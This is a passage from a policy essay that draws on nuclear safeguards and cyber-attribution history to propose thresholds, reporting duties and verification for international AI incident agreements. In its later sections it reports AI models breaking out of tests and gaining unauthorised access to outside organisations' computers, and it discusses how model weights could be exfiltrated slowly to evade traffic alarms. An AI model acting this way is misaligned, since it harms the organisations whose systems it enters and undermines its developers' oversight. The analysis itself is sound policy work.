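Weekly accounts look good enough to catch the loss of a single significant quantity. But a 5% chance of a false alarm every week means two or three false alarms a year. Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% a year raises the smallest detectable loss to about 6.7 kg, still below 8 kg. These figures leave out the error in measuring the plant's contents at the end of each week. A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), so inspectors would have to rely on less precise measurements while the plant ran.

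Slow theft is harder to catch. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard error. Adding up the weekly results would reveal such a loss less than one time in five, even if the weekly errors were independent. If the error comes from a badly calibrated instrument, it repeats every week, and adding them up hardly helps.

Seals and cameras partly make up for the gaps in material accounting. Inspectors can seal a tank of plutonium solution and film the pool that holds used fuel, making it hard to remove material without leaving evidence. Kuperman and colleagues think these measures usefully supplement accounting but can't replace it, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch. Operators also resist intrusion. In 2004, inspectors visiting Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found large parts of it hidden behind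 walls and coverings, which Brazil said protected trade secrets. AI developers would probably make the same argument.

A discrepancy can take years to resolve. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, most of it apparently stuck to the inside of the equipment. Instruments could measure this residue only to within about 15%, so they could not rule out that 8 kg was missing. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until a pressure group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by late 1996 had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg.

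Material accounting sometimes reveals losses that other systems miss. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a broken pipe in 2004 and 2005. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first warning came from the accounts, about eight months after the leak began.

All these methods also depend on knowing where the material is. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors checked its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol would not uncover every hidden plant.

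### Is 8 kilograms the right number?

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the same design with half as much plutonium would have exploded with the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and that a skilled designer could get that yield from 1 kg. American tests in 1951 had used 1 to 2 kg. Cochran and Paine wanted the IAEA to cut its figure for plutonium from 8 kg to 1 kg and for highly enriched uranium from 25 kg to 3 kg.

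To show why this mattered, they described a small fuel plant where 15 kg of plutonium sticks to the equipment each year and operators can measure the residue to within 10%. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, just under the IAEA's figure of 8 kg. With a 1 kg threshold, inspectors would have to demand a shutdown and clean-out in the first year.

The agency's spokesman said in 1994 that it had known for some time that the figures were too high, but that its member states set them. He thought a lower threshold could easily double the $68 million the agency spent each year on inspections. In a letter that Cochran and Paine reprint, the head of safeguards wrote that repeated reviews had considered the mass needed, the availability of weapons technology and the cost, and had not found enough reason to change the figures. He added that detection is a "continuum" and "not a step function",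 since inspectors have some chance of catching a diversion of any size. An industry representative suspected that the real aim of lowering the threshold was to make reprocessing unaffordable. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could build a bomb with less than the official amount.

The critics seem right about the physics, at least for states with advanced engineering. But a lower number would not have improved detection at a large plant, where inspectors would still miss most losses under 234 kg. It would have made more difference at small plants and for states with a few kilograms in storage. More than 30 years later, the IAEA still uses 8 kg.

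The safeguards figure has to be both an estimate of what is dangerous and an affordable target for inspectors. An AI agreement would do better to publish separate numbers for the dangerous amount and the amount inspectors can detect. If governments knew, for example, that the first was 1 and the second was 30, they could debate whether to pay for better detection. With a single compromise figure, they may assume that the inspections they can afford are enough to keep them safe.

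### Iran and the limits of a good measurement

On 13 June 2025 Iran had more than 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), a joint statement by Britain, France and Germany. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had measured the stock themselves, so governments had little reason to argue about its size.

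This stock did not cross the IAEA's threshold, which concerns material that goes missing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment if the material stays in peaceful use and under inspection. Iran had accepted a limit of 3.67% in a separate 2015 agreement. It exceeded that limit in July 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement, and began enriching to 60% in April 2021. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reported that Western powers planned a formal rebuke at the IAEA in September 2021 but dropped it after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring.

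The 2015 agreement had an unusually strong enforcement clause. Any of the remaining parties could restore UN sanctions after 30 days, and the Security Council would have had to vote to keep them off. This meant that a veto could not block enforcement, as it had after chlorine attacks in Syria. Britain, France and Germany still waited until August 2025 to use the clause, six years after Iran exceeded the agreement's limits. The measurement was clear, but the agreement left the timing of the response to governments that were hoping for a negotiated solution.

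On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain traces of undeclared material at several sites, so it did not depend on the 60% figure either. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack nine days later.

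The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and also ended the IAEA's measurement of the country's uranium. Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites, and the agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains uranium. In November 2025 the agency's board told Iran to account for its stock "without delay" (Iran International, *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says*, 2025). A second war began in February 2026. The timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, but in November 2026 the Western powers complained that the agency had lost track of Iran's stock for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

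Iran blames the attacks for the loss of monitoring and has told the IAEA that talks on inspections cannot proceed while it is under threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The IAEA replies that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. Its glossary classes refusal of access as an anomaly in itself, as serious as a missing significant quantity. An AI agreement could adopt this rule so that a government could not avoid crossing a threshold by refusing inspectors access.

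Another episode offers more support for numerical lines. At the UN in 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb. The line marked roughly the amount of 20% enriched uranium that Iran would need to enrich further for one weapon. For the next year Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by converting some of it for use as reactor fuel. Iran may have had other reasons, but its behaviour is consistent with deliberately staying just under the line.

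### Accidents and a trigger without a number

Nuclear accidents have their own rules, which rely much less on fixed quantities. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told other countries nothing. Two days later a worker at Forsmark, a Swedish power station more than 1,000 km away, set off a radiation alarm. Swedish experts worked out that the contamination had come from the Soviet Union, and Moscow announced the accident that evening.

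The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed in September. A state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The convention does not specify a dose or an amount of radioactivity. The government of the country where the accident happens first judges whether it meets this description, as with outbreaks under the health regulations. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report those too.

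A vague trigger is less of a problem when neighbours can measure a radioactive release. Any country with an air filter can detect a release that its neighbour has not reported, so a government expects concealment to fail. When strikes on Iran resumed in 2026, inspectors had no access to the bombed sites, but the IAEA (2026) could still tell its board on 2 March that regional monitoring had found no radiation above the usual background.

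But detecting a release does not always lead the country responsible to admit it. In autumn 2017, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in the air. French specialists traced it to a region between the Volga and the Urals that includes the Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied that there had been an accident. The levels in other countries were harmless, so a government could argue that the release had no "safety significance" abroad and that it had no duty to report it. A numerical trigger, such as a duty to report any release above a stated amount, would have ruled out that argument, but it would not have made Russia admit that the material was its own.

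The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 0, for a deviation with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is meant to be about ten times as serious as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated level 7, although Fukushima released perhaps a tenth as much radioactivity as Chernobyl. Officials rate the effects on people and the environment, the loss of barriers inside the plant, and the failure of safety systems. An event that harms nobody can reach level 3 because safety systems failed. A 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant was rated level 3 for this reason, even though no radioactive material escaped.

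The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates near misses on the same scale as disasters, which most AI reporting laws do not. But the scale works best after an event, since early ratings can be too low, as Japan's were for Fukushima. The IAEA does not want emergency crews to wait for a rating. Governments could use an AI severity scale to explain an incident to the public without using it to decide whether they had to report the incident.

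### What could play the part of plutonium for AI?

Plutonium is a good stand-in for the danger of a bomb because a state needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build any nuclear weapon. Plutonium is also scarce and difficult to make, and when someone takes some from a store, the store is short by that amount.

Computing power resembles plutonium most in the first two respects. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which officials could monitor in some of the ways they monitor nuclear plants. Computing can also be counted, which is why California and the EU both use it to decide which developers have reporting duties. But as training methods improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then five years from now 3 × 10²⁴ operations would train a model as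 capable as one that needs 10²⁶ today, and that model would fall far below California's threshold. The plutonium figure has lasted since the 1970s, despite its critics, because the physics of a chain reaction doesn't change. Computing power also measures what a developer might build, so it would be a poor way to tell whether an incident had occurred.

Counting copies of a model's weights comes closer to measuring an incident. The significant quantity would be one, since a single complete copy is enough to run the model. But a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the inspector's equation of opening stock, additions, removals and closing stock would still balance. A developer could instead measure the data leaving its computers. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, and the servers that hold them normally send out 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who copied everything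 at once would send 20 days' worth of traffic, which a simple alarm would catch. A thief who hid the copy in an extra 5% of daily traffic would need 400 days. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut that to 100 days. This is the slow-theft problem again, and a strict cap on outgoing data would work rather like a seal on a tank.

The number of hours a system runs without control would measure an incident directly. The count could begin when an authorised person orders the system to stop and end when it stops. Anyone with the logs could check the figure, but the same length of time can involve very different amounts of harm. An agent that runs on for a day inside a sealed test network may do no harm, while one with access to a bank's systems could do great damage in a minute. The IAEA faces a similar problem and sets different goals for different materials, according to how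 long each would take to turn into a bomb. An AI agreement could set limits according to what a system can reach, perhaps a day for an isolated system and a few minutes for one that can rent servers and copy itself.

Of these, a count of unauthorised copies seems the best trigger for a warning between governments, if developers can measure it. Computing power is better suited to deciding whose models the count should cover.

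### Would nuclear thresholds transfer?

At a workshop during the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, experts from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants doubted that AI could have thresholds like those in the older industries, such as the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They argued that frontier AI systems are new and keep changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that a general-purpose system can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to estimate the risk well. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

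The reply has some merit, but experience was never the main basis for nuclear risk figures. The American regulator wants the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Confirming that from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident. The world has had roughly 20,000, with several accidents. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. That method does not yet work for general-purpose AI models, so the participants' third reason is stronger than the first two.

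The nuclear industry also lacks a single agreed number for acceptable risk. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one, and British regulators judge each plant on whether its operator has reduced risk as far as practicable, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. They still think AI should borrow the general approach, in which governments define acceptable risk and operators must prove that they meet it. That seems sensible within a country. For an agreement between rivals, the significant quantity is a better model than a probability of failure, because inspectors can compare a quantity with what they find, while a probability depends on a calculation that the other side may not accept.

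### How to test a stand-in

Developers could test fairly cheaply whether they can detect unauthorised copying of a model's weights. A friendly team would try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size, quickly in some trials and slowly in others, without telling the security staff. If the staff caught 29 out of 29 attempts, the developer could be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of thefts by the methods the team used. Records from ordinary months would supply the false-alarm rate. Before writing a threshold into an agreement, governments could compare both figures with the IAEA's targets of 90% for detection and 5% for false alarms, and would know how small a leak the system could detect.

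Finding out whether any of these quantities rises with the danger will take longer. For each serious incident, researchers would need to record the computing power, the number of unauthorised copies and the hours without human control, and then see which best predicted the harm. A few dozen well-documented cases might be enough to rule out a useless measure. Developers hold most of the logs, and would have to start keeping them in a common format before the incidents happen.

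## Can responsibility be established in time? The record on cyber operations

Governments could learn from a count of unauthorised copies that a model had leaked, but not who had taken it or who should be held responsible for what happened next. They have faced the same problem with cyberattacks for about twenty years. Like AI incidents, cyberattacks are digital and easy to deny, and private groups carry out many of them. Victims' governments have often named a culprit eventually, but seldom within the day or two when a warning would be most useful.

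### Eleven norms and no definition of an incident

In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. In shortened form, the norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) ask states to:

1. cooperate to keep digital systems stable and secure
2. weigh all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard attribution is
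3. not knowingly allow internationally wrongful acts from their territory
4. exchange information and help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists
5. respect human rights online, including privacy
6. not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or knowingly support anyone who does
7. protect their own critical infrastructure
8. help a state that asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, and curb such attacks from their own territory on request
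9. keep supply chains secure and try to stop malicious tools from spreading
10. encourage people to report software flaws responsibly
11. not harm other countries' cyber emergency teams, or use their own teams for attacks

The eleventh norm is the closest to a bright line, because officials can check whether the victim was an authorised emergency team. The sixth norm is much vaguer. It covers only activity that already breaks a state's obligations under international law, and the experts let each country decide which of its infrastructure was critical.

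The norms are also poorly suited to accidents. If a company's AI model broke into a foreign power grid while working on a harmless task, the company's government could argue that neither the third norm nor the eighth applied. The third concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which are normally acts of states, and the eighth concerns "malicious" activity. An AI agreement would need to cover harmful activity from a country's territory whether or not anyone intended it.

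States have often ignored the norms. In December 2015, five months after the UN published them, hackers cut off electricity in part of Ukraine. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that states widely plant malicious software in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. The experts had also recommended a directory of officials to call about serious incidents, but states didn't set it up until May 2024.

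A UN working group open to all member states met from 2021 to July 2025 and agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at that session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that the Mechanism makes all its decisions by consensus, so a government could block any finding against itself. Meyer would like states to review each other's compliance, as they do on human rights, but the Mechanism has no procedure for this yet.

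### When a cyberattack counts as force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other but allows them to defend themselves against an "armed attack". Legal experts applied these rules to cyberspace in the *Tallinn Manual*, first published in 2013. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, explains in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds* that the manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Germany, Australia and Canada, among others, have adopted versions of this test.

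The comparison is fairly easy if an attack crashes aircraft. For attacks that cause no injury or physical damage, the manual lists factors to weigh. NotPetya, which Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp (2023) describe in detail, is a good test case for them. On 27 June 2017, Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, spread destructive software through an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The software demanded a ransom, but no key existed to recover the data. It spread through connected company networks to the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

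| Factor | What lawyers ask | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad was the harm? | Huge losses, but no reported deaths or injuries |
| Immediacy | How soon did it appear? | Within hours |
| Directness | Did the operation itself cause it? | Yes for wiped computers, less so for lost sales |
| Invasiveness | How far did the attacker intrude? | Deep into private networks, through a trusted update |
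| Measurability | Can anyone quantify the effects? | Only roughly |
| Military character | Were armed forces involved? | Yes |
| State involvement | How closely was a state involved? | Closely |
| Presumptive legality | Is this kind of act usually lawful, as propaganda is? | No |

Most of the factors point towards force. Even so, Schmitt and a co-author thought NotPetya was too small to count as force on its own, according to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that no government called it a use of force in its response. The factors have no weights or pass mark, so two lawyers could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about the answer. Severity seems to have outweighed the other factors, which makes the test work much like a damage threshold with no specified level.

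This vagueness also hurt companies. Insurers refused to pay Merck and the food producer Mondelēz because the policies excluded "warlike" acts by governments. In 2021 a court ruled for Merck, finding that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

### Why NATO names no number

Article 5 of NATO's treaty commits its members to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. NATO leaders agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, and in 2021 they added that several significant attacks together might do so. The alliance's governing council would decide each case. A 2020 NATO doctrine, which Schmitt quotes, lists factors such as severity, reversibility and interference with critical infrastructure, but gives no figure for deaths or losses.

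One reason is that the members disagree about what to count. France announced in 2019 that substantial economic damage could amount to an armed attack. The Dutch government wrote that year that there was no international consensus on attacks that cause neither deaths nor physical damage. A threshold in dollars would have committed the Dutch to the French view. An attacker could also use a published number to work out how much damage it could do without provoking a response. The admiral chosen to lead US Cyber Command told the Senate in 2014 that even the American criteria were classified.

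Counting several attacks together counters the tactic of keeping each one just below a threshold, but it makes attribution harder. If NATO is 80% sure that a particular state was behind each of five attacks, and the five judgements are independent, it can be only 33% sure that the state was behind all five, though 74% sure that it was behind at least four. In practice, the judgements would often rest on the same evidence, such as shared code, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. According to Schmitt, states have not settled whether international law allows attacks to be counted together at all.

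Any NATO member that feels threatened can also take the lesser step of calling for consultations under Article 4, which requires neither a finding of an armed attack nor an identified culprit.

### How long it took to name a culprit

| Attack | Main official attribution | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, from 27 April 2007 | Estonia's foreign minister blamed Russian government agencies on 1 May | 4 days | No allied sanctions; a court fined one student |
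| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | The US, Britain and several other governments blamed Russia on 15–16 February 2018 | 233 days | US sanctions a month later, EU sanctions in 2020 |
| Ukrainian banks, 15 February 2022 | The US and Britain blamed the GRU on 18 February | 3 days | Russia invaded six days later |
| Albania, 15 July 2022 | Albania blamed Iran on 7 September | 54 days | Albania cut diplomatic ties |

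Estonia accused Russia quickly but with weak evidence. Attackers had flooded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers with traffic after officials moved a Soviet war memorial. The foreign minister relied on internet addresses that led to Russian government computers, but attackers can route traffic through other people's machines. By September the defence minister conceded that he could not say for certain that the Kremlin had directed the attacks. In 2015, UN experts agreed that signs that an attack came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to blame that state, and that accusers should substantiate their claims.

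Technical investigation was the smaller part of the delay over NotPetya. By 3 July, within a week of the attack, security researchers had linked it to the group behind earlier attacks on Ukraine. Governments took seven more months to announce jointly that Russia was responsible. They first had to be satisfied that the group worked for the GRU, agree on a statement and decide what to do next. Outsiders cannot tell how long each step took, but the episode in February 2022 suggests that governments' willingness to assign blame publicly matters a great deal. The United States expected an invasion and wanted to expose Russia's preparations, so it published its conclusion in three days.

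Albania had more help than Estonia. Two American companies, Mandiant and Microsoft, investigated the attack on its government services, as did the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency. All four concluded that Iranian state actors were responsible, according to the Middle East Institute's *Iran's Balkan front*. Iran denied it. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, records that Albania considered asking its allies to invoke Article 5 but decided against it. NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2022), issued on 8 September, condemned the attack but only "acknowledged" the attribution to Iran by Albania and some other members. The next day hackers attacked Albania again, even though it had publicly blamed Iran and broken off relations.

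Governments can spend two months identifying a culprit before they impose sanctions, but they can't delay emergency cooperation that long. If a model is attacking hospitals from rented servers in another country, the victim's government can ask for a shutdown before anyone knows who started the attack.

### The list Biden gave Putin

Joe Biden tried to draw a firmer line in 2021. In May a criminal gang, DarkSide, forced the operator of a major American fuel pipeline to shut it down for several days. At a summit in Geneva on 16 June, Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack, by cyber or any other means. These were the sectors American policy already classed as critical, including energy, water, finance, food and "commercial facilities", a category that extends to shopping centres and casinos.

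A list that long covers much of the economy, so nothing on it stands out. Critics also said it implied permission to attack anything left off it. Sixteen days after the summit, another gang, REvil, attacked the software company Kaseya and through it as many as 1,500 businesses, although information technology was on the list. In September a third gang attacked a grain cooperative in Iowa and rejected its negotiators' argument that it was critical infrastructure.

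Biden had telephoned Putin on 9 July and said he expected Russia to act against gangs on its soil, even those the state did not sponsor, once the United States had supplied enough information. The Kremlin replied that it had received no requests for such action in the previous month. REvil's websites went offline a few days later, and in January 2022 Russia's security service arrested 14 people it described as members. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and the cooperation ended.

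The list probably changed little about what hackers attacked, and it is hard to give it much credit for the arrests, which came after months of American pressure. Biden's telephone demand is a better model for AI because it required Russia to act on information and did not require the United States to prove that Russia had ordered anything. Such a duty needs a shared record of requests, because otherwise the two governments can disagree about whether one was made.

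### An attack that nobody ordered

After a cyberattack, investigators look for the people behind the software. After an AI incident, they must also identify the model and find out whether anybody told it to do what it did. The developer may be able to answer both questions quickly if the model runs on its servers, but if anyone can download the weights, identifying the model reveals very little about who was using it.

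A state that has long blamed independent hackers for its own operations could instead blame a malfunctioning AI model. Police can sometimes arrest a hacker and ask who paid, but questioning a model may not reliably reveal why it acted.

The excuse's validity in law depends on whether a use of force has to be intentional. Most scholars who have considered the question think it does. On their view, a state that sends software to spy on a rival has not used force if the software unexpectedly wipes the rival's data. Buchan (2026) disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* and would ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the damage. He argues that if a state deploys an AI system without testing it well enough to predict what it will do, nearly all the resulting harm is foreseeable and the state is responsible.

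Buchan considers software that a state builds to copy data but that deletes data or shuts down networks on its own. As far as he knew, AI was not yet capable of this. OpenAI's models have since broken out of a test and hacked another company, so a government would now find it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable. Under Buchan's standard, each published incident makes the next one harder to excuse. This is a good reason to publish incidents, but it could also make governments reluctant to hear about them.

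### Answering for a private laboratory

Buchan's argument covers only systems that states deploy, but private companies develop the most capable models. The rule against force applies to private actors only if a state is responsible for their conduct, as CCDCOE's *Use of force* explains. Usually this means the state directed or controlled the act, or later adopted it as its own. Regulating a company or buying its products is not enough. If a laboratory's model attacked a foreign hospital without instructions, the laboratory's government would probably not have used force, however many patients died.

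The government might still have broken a duty of its own. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The court found that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Lawyers often cite this ruling in support of due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent activity on its territory from harming other states.

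The case is unusually helpful for AI because the court separated the duty to warn from the question of who was to blame. Because Albania controlled most of the evidence, the court also let Britain rely on circumstantial proof, including the close watch that Albania kept on the strait. A government that supervises its AI laboratories closely would likewise struggle to claim that it had not noticed a model attacking computers abroad.

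A government that avoids looking might have a better defence, since the duty depends on what it knew. An AI agreement could remove this advantage by requiring each government to make its developers report listed events, and by treating a developer's knowledge as the government's own when applying the deadline.

States have also been held liable for harm that private companies caused unintentionally. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that had drifted into Washington State from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia. Canada had agreed to arbitration, however, and the harm was physical. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted general rules on cross-border harm, including a duty to notify neighbours of emergencies without delay, but it limited them to activities with physical consequences. The rules might therefore not cover an AI model that deleted foreign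 bank records.

Lawyers disagree about how much further existing law goes. New Zealand and Israel have doubted that due diligence is yet a binding rule in cyberspace. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life and the precautionary principle already oblige states to regulate AI that could threaten humanity's existence. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from the heads of technology companies make international legal work urgent. Domestic law also has gaps. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make companies answer for what their systems do. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds the gaps especially serious for model developers.

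Even when interpreted generously, due diligence is a standard that requires a government to act reasonably, without specifying how many hours it has to call other governments. States could set that deadline for a short list of AI events without first agreeing on what else due diligence requires.

### Restraint or steady harm?

Defenders of vague thresholds can point out that no NATO member has invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack. Governments responded to NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, with statements, sanctions and criminal charges. If NATO had published a threshold of $5 billion, its members might have had to choose between confronting a nuclear power and backing down, over damage that may have spread further than Russia intended. Without a published threshold, they could choose a smaller response.

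But the restraint may have other causes. Cyberattacks rarely kill people, and their effects are often reversible. Commentators have offered at least eleven explanations for why cyberattacks played a smaller part than expected in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ambiguity may explain some of the restraint, but it is impossible to tell from the record how much.

The case against ambiguity is that it lets attackers keep operating below the level that provokes a serious response. Sandworm, the GRU unit behind NotPetya, had already attacked Ukraine's power supply in 2015 and 2016, but in Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp's data, NotPetya was its first operation to lead to a political attribution. An earlier joint response to the blackouts might have made the GRU more cautious. It might also have failed, since Sandworm kept attacking after NotPetya even though governments blamed it more often. EEAS's *EU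 promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026) shows that the EU was still worried about attacks on hospitals and critical infrastructure in July 2026.

The cases for ambiguity and for agreed thresholds are both reasonably strong, because they concern different responses. Ambiguity may have helped keep governments from retaliating too hard, while the lack of any agreed early step meant that smaller attacks drew little response. For AI, this favours leaving the gravest responses to judgement and agreeing in advance which events require a warning or an answer.

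### How to find out whether attribution is fast enough

The public record on cyber operations does not separate the time investigators needed to establish responsibility from the time governments took to announce it. For AI incidents, governments could record four dates: when someone noticed the event, when investigators identified the model, when they identified its operator, and when one government told another. If most of the delay came before investigators identified the model, a trigger that named particular models would be too slow. If most of it came between identifying the operator and telling another government, better forensics would not help much.

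Governments can measure the technical part of attribution before a real incident occurs. A neutral team could stage break-ins on test networks, some using AI models from several countries and others carried out by human hackers, and include attempts to frame somebody else. Investigators would have 72 hours to say whether AI was involved, which model it was and who had been running it. If they were right in 45 of 50 trials, the organisers could be 95% confident that the true success rate was between about 78% and 97%. That would be more than enough to justify a warning but perhaps not sanctions. The trials should include models with public weights, whose operators may be impossible to identify.

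No exercise can show whether a government would pass on an embarrassing result. The first serious incident that a company reports to its own government will provide better evidence, if other governments later learn when the company reported it and can compare that date with the date of the call.

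## Who could detect, check and declare an AI incident

Those dates are of little use if the company itself was slow to notice the incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model read, wrote and did. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had taken about seven months to notice even though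 it held all the records.

Detecting an event, confirming it to a government that has reason to doubt the account, and declaring that it has crossed a threshold are separate tasks. The party best able to do one is often poorly suited to the others. For example, a developer usually knows best what its model did, but a rival government has little reason to believe the developer's account.

### What each witness can see

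| Witness | What it can see | Why it may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Transcripts, logs and the model itself, if the model runs on its servers | Fines, lawsuits, lost customers, or failure to notice |
| Cloud provider | Who rents which machines, and how much computing and traffic they use | Promises of confidentiality to customers |
| Victim | The damage, and the traffic that reached its systems | Embarrassment, or not knowing that AI was involved |
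| National intelligence agency | Foreign communications and networks, satellite images, informants | Speaking may expose its sources |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Confidentiality terms, and fear of losing access |
| Whistleblower | What staff knew and what managers decided | Fear of dismissal or prosecution |

Developers can also make mistakes without knowing it, and a reporting deadline doesn't help until someone notices the fault. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks.

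A developer that does notice an incident may not be sure the law requires a report. The EU's definition of a serious incident does not mention security breaches, but Herbosch points out that the European Commission's guidelines also count serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". That wording plainly covers a break-in at the developer, but lawyers could argue about whether it covers a developer's model breaking into somebody else's computers.

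Even a candid developer may describe an incident in a way that suits its own interests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a criticism by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, of a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The dispute was over what the incidents meant, not whether they had happened. A threshold worded as "unauthorised access to another organisation's computers" would avoid that dispute because it does not depend on the model's goals.

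Whistleblowers matter most when a company has noticed an incident and decided to keep quiet. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, proposes protecting AI company employees from retaliation and giving them secure channels to the appropriate government offices. This would help the employee's own government, but telling a foreign government would in many cases probably be a crime unless an agreement specifically allowed it.

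Intelligence agencies can watch a rival without its permission, so they are the natural check on a government that stays silent about an incident. Their evidence is good enough to justify raising a question over a hotline, but they can seldom show another country how they got it, so it usually can't settle what happened.

### How governments could verify a limit on development

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns a different problem, which is whether a country is secretly training a model larger than it has promised. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. The main methods fit together in this order:

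1. **Find the chips.** Governments declare their AI chips, and inspectors visit data centres to count them. Officials also track new chips from the few factories that can make them.
2. **Check that they stay put.** Inspectors install cameras, or the chips themselves report where they are.
3. **Account for their work.** Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check a sample of the entries.
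4. **Test the models.** Evaluators run agreed tests on a model without seeing its weights.
5. **Ask people.** Inspectors interview staff, whistleblowers come forward, and each government compares the results with its own intelligence.

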